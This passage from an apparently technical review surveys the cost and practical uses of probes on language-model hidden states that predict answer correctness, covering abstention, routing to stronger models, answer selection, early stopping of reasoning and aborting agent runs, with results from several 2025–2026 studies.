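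*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the data and computing time needed to train a probe. Its probe is a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters that scores each step of a model's reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the training data consisted of about 32,000 solutions, three for each of 10,800 maths problems, and a judging model marked every step as right or wrong. Training on hidden states took about 4 hours on a GH200 graphics processor. A version that used attention weights and logits took about 32 hours, because saving attention weights rules out the fastest software for computing attention.

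The paper puts the annotation cost at about $200 per model in its main text and appendix, but its limitations section gives a cost of more than $2,000 for labelling the 32,000 solutions with DeepSeek-R1. That is either about 0.6 cents or more than 6 cents per solution. Renting one processor for four hours costs perhaps $10 or $20, so the labels cost more by either figure.

Ni and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B label its own steps, which avoids paying for an outside judge. The probe trained on these labels detected wrong steps slightly better than the one trained on DeepSeek's (average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.604 versus 0.582). Qwen had access to the reference answer while labeling, so the method still needs problems with known answers.

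Most of this work has to be repeated for a new model, because a probe's weights apply only to the hidden states of the model it was trained on. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that generating the answers took most of the computation and fitting the probe took little. Its method is meant to make probes usable across models by describing each hidden state through its products with a set of anchor examples.

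A probe may not need refitting for a closely related model. Kirin took probes that ranked finished answers for one Ouro model and applied them to two sister versions, where they came within 0.028 of the accuracy of probes trained on those versions. The same probes did no better than chance at identifying which of the model's own sampled answers were correct, though that test covered only 16 questions.

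Adapting a probe to a new kind of input can take as many resources as adapting it to a new model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and training on long prompts to get similar results took more than ten times the resources. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens, taking the highest rather than an average, so that a long harmless passage could not dilute a short harmful one.

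### Running costs

A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token it writes, and a linear probe adds 4,096 per answer. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

That comparison is with a language model that rereads the whole request. Token probabilities can also predict correctness, and the model has already computed them. A probe's low compute use is therefore a good reason to choose it over a separate verifier, but not over output probabilities.

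Published speed comparisons with verifiers also leave out the computation needed to produce the hidden states. LiLaVe scored 1,319 answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a language-model verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a GH200. Piotrowski and colleagues point out that if the verifier is about as large as the model that writes the answers, removing it at most halves the total computation. They see more value in not having to fit a second large model into memory.

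For 500 maths solutions, ReProbe took 13 or 14 seconds, including feature extraction, and eight verifiers took between 17 seconds and 8 minutes 20 seconds. The fastest and slowest verifiers both have 1.5 billion parameters, so most of the difference in their times must come from the software. The two strongest verifiers took 34 and 37 seconds, about 2.6 times as long as ReProbe.

Stated confidence takes little extra computation if the model only adds a number to its reply. Ten extra tokens make a 300-token answer about 3% longer. Reasoning about confidence first adds much more. About 200 tokens of reasoning improved stated confidence in Podolak and Verma's tests, and that many would make the same answer two thirds longer. Asking in a separate message also means processing the conversation again, unless the software has saved the earlier computation.

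Sampling agreement takes the most compute of the signals. Drawing ten 300-token answers instead of one adds 2,700 tokens. But a system that already draws ten answers to take a majority vote can calculate the agreement score without generating any more.

### Withholding an answer

The simplest use of a score is to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong, and a difficulty score is enough for that.

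Kirin tested abstention on 614 answers to 201 logic questions. When the system kept the 70% of answers with the highest scores, 92.6% were correct if the scores came from a probe, compared with 88.4% if they came from surface features such as answer length and token confidence. With the probe, about 32 of the 430 answers released were wrong, instead of about 50. When the system kept 95% of answers, the difference was within the noise.

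The probe in this test could use conclusions the model had already stated, which is not a drawback when deciding whether to release a finished answer. However, the baseline did not include whether other samples agreed. In a later comparison, Kirin added that information to the baseline, along with the length and token probabilities of each finished answer and facts about the question. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning then gave no measurable improvement. On the logic questions, it changed the area under the risk–coverage curve by −0.0004, with an interval of −0.0014 to 0.0005.

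The early probe still provided some information that agreement did not. When every other usable sample agreed with a logic answer, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so there were few errors left to catch. A probe is therefore easier to justify for abstention when the system can generate only one answer per question.

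### Passing the question to a stronger model

If a small model's answer costs $c$, a strong model's answer costs $C$, and the system sends a share $f$ of the questions to the strong model, the average cost depends on when it decides:

$$\text{before answering: } (1-f)c + fC, \qquad \text{after answering: } c + fC$$

The first formula ignores the small cost of reading the question. If the strong model costs ten times as much as the small one and receives 30% of the questions, deciding before the small model answers costs 3.7 times the price of a small-model answer, and deciding afterwards costs 4 times that price. Probes usually predict correctness more accurately once the answer exists. If this extra accuracy reduces the share sent to the strong model from 30% to 27% without more errors, the two methods cost the same.

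If the strong model costs only twice as much as the weak one, the average cost is 1.3 with the early probe and 1.6 with the later signal. The later signal would then break even only if it halved the share of questions sent to the strong model, from 30% to 15%. An early probe is therefore most useful when the two models have similar prices, or when the user can't wait for two answers.

A low score is also not enough reason to pay for the strong model, because the strong model may fail on the same question. Sending a question on is worthwhile only if the increase in the chance of a correct answer, multiplied by the value of a correct answer, exceeds the extra cost. A probe on the small model estimates only the small model's chance of being correct. Estimating the strong model's chance requires labels for its answers to some of the same questions.

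Two published systems similarly split the work between a cheap classifier and an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clear cases and sent those with middling scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error measure than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that about 2% of requests went to Flash if all requests cost the same. The version they feature most prominently sent 8% to Flash. In both cases the task was to detect misuse, and the error bars were wide.

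Ni and colleagues used ReProbe to decide which reasoning steps a larger verifier should check. On competition maths, the combination matched the verifier's performance while skipping about 56% of its checks. On university-level proofs it skipped about 31%, but only with a different threshold. With the competition maths threshold, the combination's area under the precision–recall curve on the proofs was 0.234, compared with 0.301 for the verifier alone. The saving therefore depends on having labelled examples from the task to set the threshold.

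### Choosing among several answers

A difficulty score is no help in choosing among answers to one question. The AUROCs for LiLaVe, measured on answers to many questions together, therefore overstate how well it can choose:

| Problem set | LiLaVe | Token log-probability | Stated confidence | Two language-model verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 and 0.88 |
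| GSM-Symbolic (reworked versions) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 and 0.90 |
| The same, with two extra clauses | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 and 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 and 0.90 |

The log-probability score sums the log-probabilities of the last few tokens of the answer, and Piotrowski and colleagues reported it for the number of tokens that worked best on each set. This slightly understates LiLaVe's lead, although only LiLaVe was trained on labels.

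The researchers then used the LiLaVe probe to choose among up to 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. With many samples, picking the highest-scoring answer did worse than a majority vote. They suggest that this is because more samples make it more likely that a wrong answer will get a high score. A vote weighted by the probe's scores avoided this problem and did best on all four problem sets tested, though it only slightly beat an unweighted vote on the two sets of reworked grade-school problems.

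A method that needs less compute uses the probe to decide whether to vote. The model writes one answer and draws $n$ more for a vote only if the probe's score is below a threshold. If a fraction $f$ of questions score below it, the average number of answers per question is $1 + fn$. With 16 extra answers for a quarter of the questions, the average is 5 instead of 16. Piotrowski and colleagues found that this method beat ordinary voting over a wide range of budgets, particularly small ones.

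The same idea worked for self-correction. Telling the model that its solution was wrong and asking for a new one lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points when done for every question, probably because the message was false whenever the first answer was right. Sending the message only for low-scoring answers raised accuracy substantially on two of the four problem sets and a little on the others. The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, so users would need labelled answers from each task to find it.

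ReProbe uses a probe to choose among several answers to the same question. On eight sets of maths, planning and general questions, a single answer from Qwen3-8B was correct 59.8% of the time. Drawing five or ten answers and picking one with the best version of ReProbe raised this to 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for the best verifier. Picking a correct answer whenever one was drawn would have raised it to 72.1%, so ReProbe achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

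That comparison left out token probabilities because they had been poor at finding wrong steps. Ni and colleagues included them in a smaller test with Qwen3-1.7B, which reasoned at length before answering. Sequence probability and ReProbe both raised accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%. ReProbe did better on maths (68.4% against 64.2%) but worse on general questions (48.9% against 55.3%), which it had not been trained on. The best verifier reached 63.0%. Sequence probability was therefore useful for choosing an answer even though it was poor at locating errors.

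Kirin found that an even simpler method did about as well as a probe. On 39 logic questions with four sampled answers each, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as length and whether the answer had a final line picked correctly 35 times. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one response contained no usable answer, and avoiding those responses explained much of the success.

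Discarding weak answers early did not reduce token use in Kirin's simulation. For each of 180 hard logic questions, the method started six answers, kept the two with the highest probe scores after 80 tokens, and returned the one with the higher score at the end. It reached 45.6% accuracy with 868 tokens per question. Finishing three answers and returning the one the same probe scored highest reached 40.6% with 814 tokens. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 12.2 points.

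### Stopping reasoning early

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used a probe to decide when to stop the reasoning. They split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. They trained the probe, a small neural network, to predict this mark from the last-layer hidden state at the end of the part. Each training set contained at most 1,000 examples.

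At run time, the model stops at the first intermediate answer whose score exceeds a threshold. This cut generated tokens by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. The probe needs almost no computation, and the developer has to generate the chains of reasoning for its labels only once, so even a smaller saving could make the probe worthwhile in a heavily used system.

A probe that detected only easy questions, where the first answer is usually right, would also save tokens by stopping early, so the saving doesn't show that the probe detects when the model has found the right answer. A useful practical baseline is a rule without a probe, such as stopping when two successive answers agree.

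Stopping also depends heavily on calibration, because the system compares each score with a fixed threshold as it arrives. On familiar problems, the probes' ECE was between 0.01 and 0.14. Zhang and colleagues also applied a probe trained on the MATH dataset for an 8-billion-parameter model to AIME, a harder maths competition. Its AUROC was 0.76, only 0.04 below that of a probe trained on AIME, but its ECE was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe. If the probe is overconfident, as is likely on harder problems, the system would stop at wrong answers that the model might have gone on to correct.

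A system could try to stop even before the model states an intermediate answer. The probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of a part, about 69% halfway through and 65% after the first tenth. Waiting for the answer therefore uses some extra tokens but makes the prediction considerably more accurate.

### Aborting an agent

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as editing files and running tests. A failed attempt can use a great many tokens, so it is tempting to stop one that seems to be going badly. Suppose a fresh attempt costs $C$ tokens and succeeds with probability $p_0$, and the current attempt needs $R$ more tokens and will succeed with probability $p$. Starting again gives more expected successes per token only if

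$$\frac{p}{R} < \frac{p_0}{C}, \quad \text{that is, if } p < p_0\,\frac{R}{C}$$

Suppose a fresh attempt at a task succeeds half the time and uses 100,000 tokens, and the current attempt has used 20,000. Stopping to start again is worthwhile only if the current attempt's chance of success has fallen below 40%. The score must therefore distinguish between attempts at the same task, since a hard task will be just as hard the second time.

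A weak monitor almost never justifies stopping an attempt. If scores for successful and failing attempts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.55 would put the chance of success below 40% for only about 1% of attempts. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.84 would do so for two thirds of failing attempts and 16% of successful ones.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested such monitors on records of agents that had attempted the same tasks several times. They compared successes with failures on the same task by the same model. Early in an attempt, most of the monitors had a within-task AUROC between about 0.50 and 0.55. These included two published systems and classifiers trained on the agent's visible behaviour.

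Hidden-state probes did no better. On 500 programming tasks with ten attempts each, linear probes on two open models had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513 over the first ten turns. For the second model, Laguna-XS.2, the test was precise enough to rule out an AUROC above about 0.55. The same hidden states predicted the length of the text so far and the code repository almost perfectly, so they had been extracted correctly.

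They then simulated trying to solve as many of these tasks as possible with a fixed number of tokens. At each step, a policy chose a task, drew one of its recorded attempts at random, subtracted the tokens that attempt had used from the budget, and removed the task if the attempt had succeeded. A policy that used a monitor to decide whether to abort each attempt after five turns solved no more tasks than one that worked through the tasks in order.

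Choosing the right tasks made a much larger difference. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 of the 500 tasks by taking them in order. It solved 162 under a policy that started from another model's results and favoured tasks with a high chance of success per token. Ranking the tasks by the other model's success rate and their average token use raised this to 167, and a policy given the true success rates reached 173. These policies relied on average token use computed from the full records, which nobody would have for new tasks. Counting solved tasks also rewards skipping hard ones, which doesn't help someone who needs a particular task done.

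With the monitor added, the task-choosing policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Using simulated monitors of known quality, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that aborting began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. On a second collection of tasks, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. This is probably because the policy already chooses easy tasks when the budget is tight, so there are few failing attempts to abort.

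Those thresholds come from replayed records and will differ for other tasks and budgets. Monitors also become more accurate as an attempt goes on, though less of the attempt is then left to save. For agents based on Llama 3 models, the within-task AUROC of a behavioural classifier rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.599 after ten and 0.653 after twenty. The outcomes of weaker agents were easier to predict. In a comparison of 17 models, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest, close to the lower threshold, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.
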